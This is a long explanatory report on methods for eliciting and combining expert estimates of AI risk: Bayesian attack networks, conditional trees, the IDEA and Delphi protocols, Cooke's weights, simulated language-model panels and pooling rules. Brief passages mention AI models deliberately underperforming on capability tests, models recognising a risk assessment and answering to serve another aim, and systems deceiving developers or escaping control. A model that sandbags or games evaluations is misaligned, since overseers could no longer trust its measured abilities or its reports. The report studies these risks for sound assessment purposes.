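Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose an attack has five necessary steps, and an expert considers each one separately and gives it a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the probability that the whole attack succeeds is 0.5⁵, or about 0.031.

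Now suppose the expert's 50% comes from not knowing how useful AI is to attackers. In half of all possible worlds it is very useful, and each step succeeds 90% of the time. In the other half it is nearly useless, and each step succeeds 10% of the time. Every step still has an overall chance of 50%, but the probability of all five is

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.295.

This is more than nine times the figure for independent steps. Success at the first step is a strong sign that the attack is taking place in the world where AI is useful, so an expert who reasons correctly should raise the estimates for the other steps:

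| Step | Probability, ignoring earlier steps | Probability if all earlier steps succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% |
| All five | 3.1% | 29.5% |

SaferAI asks its experts to assume that the previous step succeeded. This is the right question in principle, but it is hard to answer well. An expert may read "assume the attackers have gained access" as background, forget that it is also evidence about the attackers' skill, and answer 50% again. Organisers could check for this by asking about a later step twice, with and without that assumption. If the two answers are the same, the organisers should ask the expert why.

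The same mistake has the opposite effect when attackers have alternative routes. If any one of the five steps were enough for success, assuming independence would give a 97% chance that at least one works. In the two-worlds case the chance is only 70%, because all five routes tend to fail together.

Another solution is to put the shared cause into the network. The expert would estimate how likely it is that AI is very useful to attackers, and then the chance of each step if it is and if it isn't. SaferAI's networks already do this for an AI model's benchmark score, which affects many of the factors. But they don't do it for the issue that divided the two groups in the earlier workshop, which was how much success on such benchmarks reveals about real attacks. If group B is right, the estimates for most steps are too high, and if group A is right, many of them may be too low. Drawing all the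 values from one expert at a time keeps some of this connection between steps. It doesn't help when an expert is unsure which group is right, because the simulation draws each of that expert's values separately.

Shared causes can also affect the evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of testers who fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, because they didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately performed badly. Every estimate that relies on the test would then be too low. SaferAI expects that this possibility would matter more than any other factor if its networks included it.

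### Whether the steps beat a direct answer

Jakub Krys defended SaferAI's narrow questions in an online discussion that was partly about such connections. The commenter who preferred to ask experts for the total yearly risk argued that multiplying the factors leaves out how people react. For example, if a type of attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will try it, and if the damage becomes severe, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene.

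Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. In the first, attacks rarely work, and criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, of which 1% succeed. In the second, attacks work well, and criminals make 10,000 attempts, of which 10% succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is the average of 10 and 1,000, or 505 a year. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives 5,500 × 5.5%, or about 303, which is too low because attempts and success rates rise together. The defenders' reaction would lower the true figure, and it is hard to say in advance which effect is larger.

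Krys agreed that the models' biggest drawback was probably that they are static. Statistical functions called copulas can connect factors without specifying why they move together, but the experts would have to estimate how strong each connection is. He was not sure this would improve the result if they estimated badly. He also doubted that a direct question would handle these reactions better. An expert asked for the total has to imagine attackers, defenders and governments at once, and different experts would probably imagine different scenarios without anyone noticing.

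They also disagreed about how to interpret agreement among experts. Krys saw it as an advantage of narrow questions that panels reach consensus on them more easily. The commenter thought this was a bad reason to prefer them, and argued that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. The organisers hide that disagreement when they choose the model themselves.

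This is a good objection, but an expert may instead accept both the steps and the model and still give a direct answer that contradicts them, as the expert in the worked case did, with estimates that implied 13.2% and a direct answer of 5%. To find out which explanation is right, organisers have to ask for the total as well as the steps and discuss any difference. Krys said his team would like to use both approaches and compare them, but had not had the time or money.

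Krys cited the elicitation textbook *Uncertain Judgements* in support of narrow questions. It refers to work by O'Hagan (1988), Wright and colleagues (1994) and Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996) as evidence that splitting a question produces better judgements. Krys added that this research is old and may not apply to SaferAI's kind of model.

Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong reached a more qualified conclusion in *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?* (1994). In their experiments, 280 people estimated quantities, either directly or by estimating several parts and multiplying them. Splitting the problem made the estimates more accurate when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it. For other quantities, splitting often made the estimates less accurate.

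This result gives SaferAI's method some support, because the number of attacks in a year and the total damage they cause are extreme and uncertain quantities. Estimating whether one step will succeed is less like the problems where splitting helped. The experiments also used quantities whose true values the researchers knew, and they did not test long chains of events with shared causes, where SaferAI's method seems most likely to go wrong.

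The commenter also doubted that experts could learn much from benchmark scores about the likely impact of a model such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in 2026. He thought they would do better with a full description of what the model can do. Krys said that relying on two cybersecurity benchmarks was probably the main limitation of the current approach. Some of his experts had complained that a benchmark task had little to do with the step they were estimating. His team is adding other evidence, including more realistic tests and incident records.

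Even if a direct answer were more accurate, a company could not use it to decide which part of an attack to defend against. Estimating each step is worth the effort for that purpose, and an error that affects all the steps equally may not change which one matters most. The estimate of total damage is much more vulnerable to missing routes and shared causes. For now, it makes sense to rely on SaferAI's models more for locating disagreements and weak points than for estimating the amount of damage.

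### Finding events that would change an expert's mind

Cybersecurity experts know roughly what steps an attack involves. Nobody has a comparable list of steps for the loss of human control over AI, and Krys said his team was taking a more qualitative approach to that hazard. For a hazard like this, organisers first have to find out which events are worth asking about.

McCaslin and colleagues built *conditional trees*, simple Bayesian networks in which each event makes a final outcome more or less likely. The outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, which they defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. In interviews of about an hour, their 21 experts and three superforecasters estimated the probability of this outcome, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability considerably. The organisers offered $1,000 for a question that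 turned out to be among the most valuable.

A question-writing team that included the interviewers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters, who all thought extinction unlikely, then rated the questions, spending about a minute on each. The organisers used these ratings, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the views of more worried experts, to choose questions for a longer survey. The survey software checked each answer against the rule that P(H and C) cannot exceed P(H), and asked people to revise answers that broke it.

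To compare the questions, McCaslin and colleagues used *value of information*, a measure of how much a person expects to change their mind on learning the answer. In the notation used earlier for a harm *H* and a condition *C*, it is

VOI = P(C) × D(P(H|C), P(H)) + P(not C) × D(P(H|not C), P(H)).

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between a new probability *q* and an old one *p*:

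D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The value is zero if the answer would change nothing. It is greatest if the answer would settle for certain whether the harm will occur, in which case it equals −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where *p* is P(H). Dividing by this maximum gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the question can be expected to remove. Here are three conditions for an expert who puts the probability of a harm at about 13%:

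| Condition | P(C) | P(H\|C) | P(H\|not C) | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A self-replicating AI system exists | 40% | 30% | 2% | 22% |
| An event with little connection to the harm | 40% | 14% | 13% | 0.03% |
| A dramatic but very unlikely warning sign | 0.1% | 90% | 13.1% | 0.4% |

The dramatic warning sign would change the expert's mind most if it happened, but asking about it isn't very useful because the expert is almost certain it won't happen.

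For the superforecasters, the most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths to which the world responded ineffectively. Learning the answer would remove an average of 6.3% of their uncertainty. The second most informative question, at 3.6%, was whether by 2030 AI systems would prevent large numbers of people from doing things such as voting, travelling or using their money. McCaslin and colleagues compared the interview questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites, none of which scored more than 0.3%. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions that would be settled later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

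The comparison somewhat favours the interview questions. The organisers chose many of them because they rated highly in the quick round, and the same eight superforecasters took part in that round. They chose the website questions mainly for their popularity, and people don't usually write questions for those websites to predict human extinction. With only eight people, one strong opinion can also push a question to the top, as happened with the one about voting and travel. The interviews may well produce better questions, but the factor of nine doesn't reliably measure how much better.

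Eleven experts who were worried about AI answered a shorter survey and also rated the question about voting and travel as the most informative for 2030. If the event in that question happened, the two groups would still be far apart. The superforecasters' probability of extinction would rise by a factor of about 13 on average, from 0.25% to roughly 3%, and the experts' by a factor of about two, from 17% to roughly 32%.

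An event can be informative without being a cause. One of the superforecasters' highest-rated questions was about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. High revenue would presumably be a sign that AI had become powerful and widespread, but reducing that revenue through a tax would not necessarily make extinction less likely. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask the interviewees whether their events were causes, so a conditional tree can help a government decide what to monitor, but deciding what to prevent would require further evidence.

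Ratings of single questions are not enough to build a tree with several levels, because the events may depend on one another. The superforecasters therefore also gave forecasts for every combination of "yes" and "no" answers to four of the best questions. This avoids assuming that the events are independent, but the number of combinations doubles with each added question, from 16 for four questions to 1,024 for ten.

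### Mapping shared causes

A group of experts can look for such connections before estimating any probabilities. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone propose that experts identify important milestones in AI progress and then together draw a causal map of them. An arrow from one milestone to another means progress on the first would contribute to the second. Cremer and Whittlestone apply the idea to the harmful effects of language models and to progress towards high-level machine intelligence.

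Their "canaries" are milestones that would give early warning of major changes. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good candidate. Suppose the experts think that an AI system would need a memory that stays reliable for several weeks to replicate itself in the wild, deceive its developers over a long period or run a large cyber-attack. The map would have arrows from memory to all three hazards, so a breakthrough in memory would be a reason to reassess each of them.

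A map of this kind needs no probabilities, so people from different fields can work on it together more easily, but it can't produce an estimate of risk by itself. The arrows also show only what the experts believe about the causes, and those beliefs may be wrong. If AI systems reach one of the hazards without long-term memory, a government that watches only for progress in memory will get no warning.

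The map could still prevent the most serious error in multiplying steps. A milestone that leads to several hazards, or to several steps of the same hazard, is a shared cause like the one that made the probability of all five steps 0.295 instead of 0.031. Organisers who find one can add it to the Bayesian network as a separate node and ask how likely each step is with and without it. This roughly doubles the number of questions about the affected steps, so organisers can use the value-of-information measure to decide which shared causes are worth the panel's time.

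## Choosing the experts and running the rounds

Building a causal model of an AI hazard often requires knowledge that no single profession has. Suppose organisers want to know how much an AI model would help an untrained person produce a dangerous virus. A virologist knows where beginners usually go wrong, a tester of AI models knows whether the model's advice would prevent those mistakes, and an intelligence analyst knows something about who might try.

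Jackson and colleagues held a workshop on AI risk modelling with 22 experts. Participants said that meaningful estimates require people who know both AI and the field it affects, and that such people are very rare. Jackson and colleagues expect more specialists to gain a practical understanding of AI over time.

Until it does, organisers can put people from different fields on one panel and brief them on each other's subjects. They can also split the question and ask each person only about the part they know, as long as everyone has the same situation in mind.

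### What credentials predict

Experts need to know their subject, apply that knowledge to unfamiliar circumstances, and express their uncertainty in numbers. A virologist who has grown viruses for thirty years may never have thought about how well a beginner with a chatbot would do, and may have no practice in distinguishing a 5% chance from a 20% one.

Organisers often choose experts by their education, years of experience, reputation among colleagues or how they rate their own expertise. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports that in many fields these don't correlate with the ability to make good estimates under uncertainty. Choosing by credentials also tends to produce panels of similar people and to exclude others who know the subject well. One member of a panel sometimes does better than the whole group, but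 organisers can rarely tell in advance which one.

A panel on viruses still needs virologists, but the most eminent virologist may not be the best at estimating probabilities. Recruiting several people with different backgrounds is therefore safer than relying on one famous name. For their own study, Hemming and colleagues asked each participant to nominate three experts and three people not considered experts who might have some insight.

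### Four ways to run a panel

Once the organisers have a panel, they have to limit three common problems. Experts can stay too close to the first number that comes to mind (*anchoring*), a senior or forceful member can sway the others (*dominance*), and experts can give ranges that are too narrow (*overconfidence*). Four well-known protocols deal with these problems differently.

In a Delphi study, experts answer in anonymous rounds and read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons between rounds. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi. Experts research the question and give a private estimate, discuss the results, and give a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

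The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, usually brings the experts together in a meeting. They write down their own judgements, discuss them with a facilitator, and then agree on a single probability distribution. The facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would think after hearing the whole discussion, so the distribution doesn't have to match what any of them believes.

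Roger Cooke's *classical model* combines experts' estimates without requiring the experts to agree. They answer the questions of interest along with test questions whose answers the organisers know, and the model gives more weight to the estimates of those who do better on the test questions.

| Protocol | Anchoring | Dominance | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | First answers are independent, but the panel's numbers can become an anchor in later rounds | Experts don't know who said what | No standard remedy |
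| IDEA | Experts give the lowest and highest values before a best guess | Experts discuss openly but estimate in private | Experts rate their confidence in their own range |
| SHELF | Experts set plausible limits before a central value | Private judgements come first, then much depends on the facilitator | The facilitator asks what could explain a value outside the limits |
| Classical model | No specific remedy | Experts usually answer separately | Experts whose ranges miss the truth too often lose weight |

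The protocols differ most over whether experts should agree. Hemming and colleagues warn against treating consensus as the goal of an elicitation, although a single agreed distribution is convenient for risk modeling. If SaferAI had asked its two groups of cybersecurity experts for one agreed answer, readers might never have learned that the groups disagreed. For disputed AI hazards, it seems better to have experts give their final estimates privately.

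### IDEA's four-step question

When estimating a quantity under the IDEA protocol, experts give four numbers in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and their confidence in the range. SaferAI collected the same four numbers from its panel.

Suppose the question is how many cyber-attacks in 2028 will each cost a company over $1 billion. An expert answers 2, 9 and 4, with 60% confidence. Another expert's range might come with 95% confidence, so the organisers can't compare the two until they have converted both to the same level, usually 80% or 90%. To convert to 80%, they stretch each side of the range in proportion:

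new lowest = best − (best − lowest) × 80/60 = 4 − 2 × 1.33 = 1.3

new highest = best + (highest − best) × 80/60 = 4 + 5 × 1.33 = 10.7.

The expert's range of 2 to 9 at 60% confidence therefore becomes 1.3 to 10.7 at 80%.

This calculation is only a convention. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of the best guess, the 80% range would be wider, at about 1 to 11.6. Stretching can also produce impossible values. If an expert gives a lowest value of 1, a highest value of 9 and a best guess of 4, with 50% confidence, stretching the range lowers the bottom to −0.8 attacks, which the organisers have to raise to zero. It is a good idea to show experts their converted ranges and let them object.

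The fourth step is there because people are bad at giving a range for a confidence level someone else has chosen. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested this with epidemiologists and ecologists in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010). When experts had to give a range at a set level of 80%, it contained the truth only about 52% of the time. With the four-step question, the figure rose to about 68%, though the experts were still overconfident.

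If the answer is itself a probability, organisers usually leave out the fourth step, because it is hard to say what 60% confidence in a probability of 5% to 20% would mean.

Hemming and colleagues tested the whole protocol on the future of the Great Barrier Reef. They invited 305 people, and 76 took part remotely in eight randomly chosen groups. The 14 questions included how many days the water would be warmer than 28°C and how many coral-eating starfish there would be on one reef. The organisers gave background data only where a question needed it, because people can anchor on past figures.

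The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than those of individuals. Estimates also improved in the second round, partly because the discussion had revealed that people understood some questions differently. This is encouraging evidence for the protocol, but the answers were available fairly soon from existing monitoring programmes, such as marine scientists' starfish counts. No comparable programme monitors AI systems' escapes from human control.

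### Cooke's weights

In the classical model, experts usually give three values for each quantity. They think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should on average have one true answer in the first interval, nine in each of the middle two and one in the last.

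The *calibration score* measures how well the results fit this pattern. If *N* is the number of test questions, *p*ₖ the probability of each interval and *s*ₖ the share of true answers that fell in it, the organisers calculate

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

*T* is zero if the fit is perfect and grows as the fit gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance, so a high score is good. The organisers find this probability from a standard chi-squared distribution.

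An expert could do well on calibration with very wide ranges that help nobody. The *information score* therefore rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organisers take a background range that covers all the experts' values and the true answer, with a margin of 10% on each side. If *r*ₖ is the share of that background range that an expert's interval takes up, the information score is the average over all questions of

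Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ).

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Suppose two experts have answered 20 test questions, and their ranges are similar for every question:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each interval | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.97 | 0.006 |
| Values given, on a background range of 0 to 100 | 20, 50, 80 | 35, 50, 65 |
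| Information score | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Product of the scores | 0.22 | 0.005 |
| Weight | 98% | 2% |

Expert B's ranges are half as wide as A's and score 3.5 times as high for information. But the true value fell outside B's ranges eight times out of 20 instead of the expected two, and B's calibration score is about 160 times lower than A's. Calibration nearly always decides the weights, because it can vary between experts by factors of hundreds. The organisers may also give no weight to experts below a minimum calibration score, which they set at the level that makes the combined panel score best on the test questions.

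Critics object that the weights depend heavily on which test questions the organisers choose. They also point out that the calibration score is not a *proper* scoring rule, so experts can sometimes expect a higher score by misstating their beliefs.

Another problem is that the calibration score assumes the test questions are independent, but organisers often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. One unexpected event can then push many true answers in the same direction, making an expert who was wrong about only that event look badly calibrated. Calleo (2026) simulated this in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, and a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real social science studies, 18 to 21 test questions provided only about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.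 Calleo proposes corrected scores, but they require an estimate of how closely the questions are related.

Good test questions are especially hard to find when the subject is future AI. Nobody knows the answers to questions about 2030, so organisers would have to use substitutes, such as a laboratory's unpublished benchmark results or last quarter's count of cyber-attacks. Well-connected specialists may already have heard the results. Someone good at predicting benchmark scores may also be no better than others at estimating how much damage a self-replicating system would do.

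The answers would also be closely related, because one surprisingly strong new model could beat expectations on 20 benchmarks at once. Adding questions helps only up to a point. Calleo shows that if an expert's errors on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least ρ, the questions are worth fewer than 3.684/ρ independent ones, however many there are. This limit is about 15 for a correlation of 0.25 and about seven for 0.5.

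Cooke's weights therefore suit some parts of an AI risk model better than others. Organisers can find test questions similar to those about the number of ransom attacks in a year or the average payment. They can't find similar questions for the probability that humans lose control of AI, and weights based on unrelated questions could give little or no influence to an expert whose estimate is good.

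### A Delphi study with 272 experts

The largest panel on AI hazards so far used the Delphi method. Saeri and colleagues recruited its 272 members from 37 countries through an expert database, recommendations from participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. They invited 826 people through the database and the recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey.

Panel members for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. They included risk managers at banks, staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, academics and government policymakers. Only nine said they worked for a leading AI company.

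Experts decided for themselves which of the 24 risks they knew enough about to rate. For "dangerous capabilities", 120 claimed expertise, compared with 84 for weapons and cyber-attacks and 34 for environmental harm. This spares people from guessing about unfamiliar subjects, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that those who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried in general.

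For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The organisers defined every level for ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
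| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

"Catastrophic" originally began at $10 billion. After testing, Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage in a year. They left the gap between the two figures because they decided that a sixth level would make the task too demanding.

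The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers and other members' anonymous comments, with summaries, and could revise their own ratings. The survey filled in their previous answers. This saved time and may have helped keep people in the study, as 214 of the 272 (79%) completed all three rounds. Pre-filling the answers also makes it harder to interpret how they changed, because an expert who left a rating unchanged may have considered and rejected the other arguments, or may just have clicked through to the next page.

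Assuming no new safeguards, the panel judged 18 of the 24 risks at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. With "pragmatic" safeguards, the experts lowered their ratings for every risk, and only five stayed above 10%. Among the risks rated most severe, competition between AI developers had the largest relative drop in probability, from about 17% to 7%.

The result is less alarming than it sounds. A loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked about the deaths of over a tenth of humanity. The 10% figures are also averages, which a few high answers can raise. If eight of ten experts say 2% and two say 50%, the average is 11.6%, although most of the panel thinks a catastrophe very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

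Some of the 18 risks also have estimates close to 10%, which Saeri and colleagues describe as a reference level for comparing risks. The estimate for false information, for example, was 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1%. Saeri and colleagues say that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% level. It would also be wrong to add up the 18 probabilities, because many of the catastrophes could have the same cause.

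The ranking changed when the organisers asked everyone, not just the specialists, to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyber-attacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the panel. Overreliance on AI was eighth on this list but only 20th in the specialists' severity ratings. The difference may come from who answered or from what "concern" means to people, so asking specialists and non-specialists the same severity question would be useful.

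### Whether discussion makes experts agree

Experts' answers tend to move closer together after they see or discuss each other's views. In SaferAI's study of ransom attacks, a measure of spread in the human experts' answers fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second, according to *Scalable Delphi*.

Groups that discuss the same question separately can still reach very different estimates. The same paper reports an average gap of 16.6 percentage points between groups in SaferAI's earlier malware workshop. If the organisers had run only one group, they could have mistaken its agreement for a settled expert view. Splitting a panel into at least two groups takes little extra work and helps to show how much of the agreement depends on who took part in the discussion.

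Discussion is most clearly useful when people disagree because they have misunderstood the question, as in the reef study and the OECD's work on numeracy tests. When experts disagree about the evidence, moving towards the group is less clearly good. An expert may have heard a better argument or may just not want to be the odd one out, and the revised estimate looks the same in both cases.

Measures of consensus also need care. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to rate how vulnerable various groups, such as AI users and developers, are to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. They counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% (50% in another part of the paper) were exactly the median. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 but only 14% of those with a median of 3.

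Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable, but part of the contrast follows from how medians work. If the median is 5, at least half of the experts must have chosen 5, so the second condition is already nearly met. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee this, since it can come from a panel whose answers are spread evenly from 1 to 5.

### Language models as stand-in experts

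A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A large risk model can need hundreds of estimates, and new AI models may appear before the panel finishes. For these reasons, SaferAI used language models instead of experts for most of its attack types, and *Scalable Delphi* tests how well language models perform in that role.

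The paper simulates a panel with five copies of a language model, each told to answer as a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each copy gives an estimate with reasons. A sixth copy, acting as mediator, writes an anonymous summary, and the panel answers again.

The first test used three cybersecurity benchmarks on which researchers had already measured 10 to 23 AI agents. The organisers hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. This is how far the estimates were from the true success rates on average, in percentage points:

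| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Llama-4 Maverick | Guessing the average of the other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 10.8 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 16.7 |

The paper's main result is a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 between the estimates and the truth for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and two of the three openly available models tested. For the third, Llama-4 Maverick, the correlation was only 0.74 on Cybench and 0.86 on CyberGym, so an organiser can't assume that every language model is suitable.

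These results are weaker evidence about hazardous AI than they seem. The panel answered in a single round, without the Delphi method's feedback, and relied heavily on knowing which agents it was judging. When the organisers replaced the names of the agents and the benchmark with neutral labels, the correlation on Cybench dropped from 0.97 to −0.22. Restoring the description of the benchmark barely raised it, while restoring the agents' names recovered most of the loss. A model that nobody has built yet has no name or reputation to go by. On CyberGym, the largest error was for the agent that outperformed all the others, and forecasts of future AI also have to deal with systems that outperform existing ones.

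The simulated experts were also overconfident. Depending on the benchmark, the true value lay within their plausible ranges only 39% to 80% of the time.

*Scalable Delphi* then compares simulated panels with human ones. On SaferAI's malware question, GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of the more worried human group by an average of 5 percentage points, much less than the two human groups differed from each other. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates, which differed from the same group's by 12.8 points. Each human group had only a few people, so a close match could easily be luck. The biggest disagreement was over the third puzzle, which takes people a long time mainly because it is tedious. The simulated panels estimated 51% to 61%, well above both human groups.

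On the ransom attacks, simulated and human panels gave similar probabilities but differed on quantities such as the number of attackers and the average ransom. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of these figures, $165,000, although the question was about the payment alone. After the organisers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. It is useful to be able to inspect the reasoning and repeat the exercise in this way. But the organisers looked for an ambiguity because the answers differed from the human ones, so the later agreement is weaker evidence than agreement at the first attempt would have been.

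The paper also uses simulated panels to repeat a 2019 study in which human experts estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050, assuming strong warming, the simulated panels' medians were about 65 millimetres, while the human median was 120. When the organisers added measurements from after the original study, GPT-5.1's estimates fell by 11% to 28%. Updating a human panel this way would mean consulting all the experts again.

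Simulated specialists based on the same language model give similar answers, so five of them are not equivalent to five people. In the first round on the ransom attacks, different specialists based on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, and by 0.5 points after reading the mediator's summary. When the same specialist was based on a different model, the answers differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 points afterwards. To get a realistic idea of the uncertainty, organisers should therefore use several language models and keep the first-round answers, since the final spread within one panel will be far too narrow.

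Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop were interested in simulated experts because human ones are scarce, but some doubted that the method had enough evidence behind it. Language models' estimates reflect their training data, which may cover some subjects much better than others. Most AI hazards have no known answers to check the estimates against, and comparing them with human answers only partly solves this, because human panels disagree as well.

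Jackson and colleagues also note that the approach is circular, because AI systems would be estimating the risk from AI systems of the same kind. If language models share a blind spot about what they can do, the risk estimate will contain it. More capable models might also recognise a risk assessment and give answers that serve some other aim. Even if simulated experts were as accurate as people, policymakers might not trust them. Jackson and colleagues favour combining automated estimates with human oversight.

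One low-risk way to combine them is to test a draft questionnaire on a simulated panel before the human experts see it. If most of the simulated experts misread a question, as they did with the ransom payments, the organisers can rewrite it after only a few queries. They can also use the simulated answers to find the estimates that affect the total most, and have the human experts spend their limited time on those.

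## Combining the answers and reading the disagreement

Whether the estimates come from people or from language models, someone usually wants a single figure at the end. Suppose that five experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Three common *pooling rules*, which are formulas for combining several answers into one, give quite different results:

| Pooling rule | Combined probability |
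|---|---|
| Mean | 15.2% |
| Median | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% |

To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the organisers convert each probability *p* to odds, p/(1 − p). They multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back to a probability. Here the fifth root is about 0.042, which converts to a probability of 0.042/1.042, or 4.0%.

### Choosing a pooling rule

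The mean is the right answer if exactly one expert has the correct probability and the organisers have no idea which. Also, if each expert's probabilities for a set of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100%, so do the means, whereas the medians may not. But high answers dominate the mean when an event is unlikely. The expert who says 50% contributes 10 of the 15.2 percentage points, and the result would barely change if the lowest answer were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand.

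The median limits the influence of any one person, including someone who mistypes an answer, but it does not reflect how far the other answers are from the middle. If the two highest answers were 6% and 7% instead of 20% and 50%, the median would still be 5%.

The geometric mean of odds suits small probabilities because it treats differences as ratios, so going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to about 53%. This also makes it sensitive to extreme answers. If the expert with the lowest estimate says one in a billion instead, the combined figure drops from 4.0% to 0.27%, and a single answer of zero makes the combined figure zero.

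Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests a related method, logarithmic pooling, for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. He writes that averaging, unlike this method, depends on the order in which the organisers combine the experts, but in his example the two methods behave alike. A better argument concerns new evidence. Suppose all five experts learn of an incident that they consider four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so each multiplies their odds by four. With the geometric mean of odds, the combined probability rises to 14.4%, whether the experts update before the organisers pool their answers or the organisers update the pooled figure. The mean gives 30% in the first case and 42% in the second. (The median passes this test too, at 17.4% both ways.)

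None of this shows which rule for combining answers would forecast AI catastrophes best. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters. That is a good reason to pool answers, but the comparison is with individuals rather than other rules, and it covers only questions that had already been resolved.

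Whichever rule the organisers use to combine the answers, they also need to publish the spread. A panel in which all five experts say 5% has the same median as the panel above, but a government might react very differently if it knew that one of the five put the chance of a catastrophe at 50%. The simplest solution is to publish every answer anonymously. If the experts fall into distinct groups, each group also needs its own combined estimate.

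### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to find out whether argument would bring such groups closer to agreement. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the 169 participants were either experts in fields relevant to existential risk or superforecasters.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams with others from their own group, later joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. They could revise their forecasts along the way, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

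The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasters, so for distant questions they used *reciprocal scoring*, a method that *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* had proposed earlier that year. It rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. If those others are skilled and try to be accurate, a good prediction of their answer should also be a good estimate of the truth. But the method rewards people equally for predicting the others' mistakes. Someone who thinks a risk is 20% but knows that the superforecasters will say 0.4% gets the best score by predicting 0.4%.

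*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the participants with the best reciprocal scores gave the lowest probabilities of AI risk, and counts this in favour of the superforecasters' low figures. This is weak support, because people who share the prevailing view probably find it easier to predict.

The groups remained far apart. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these medians for 2100:

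| Outcome caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

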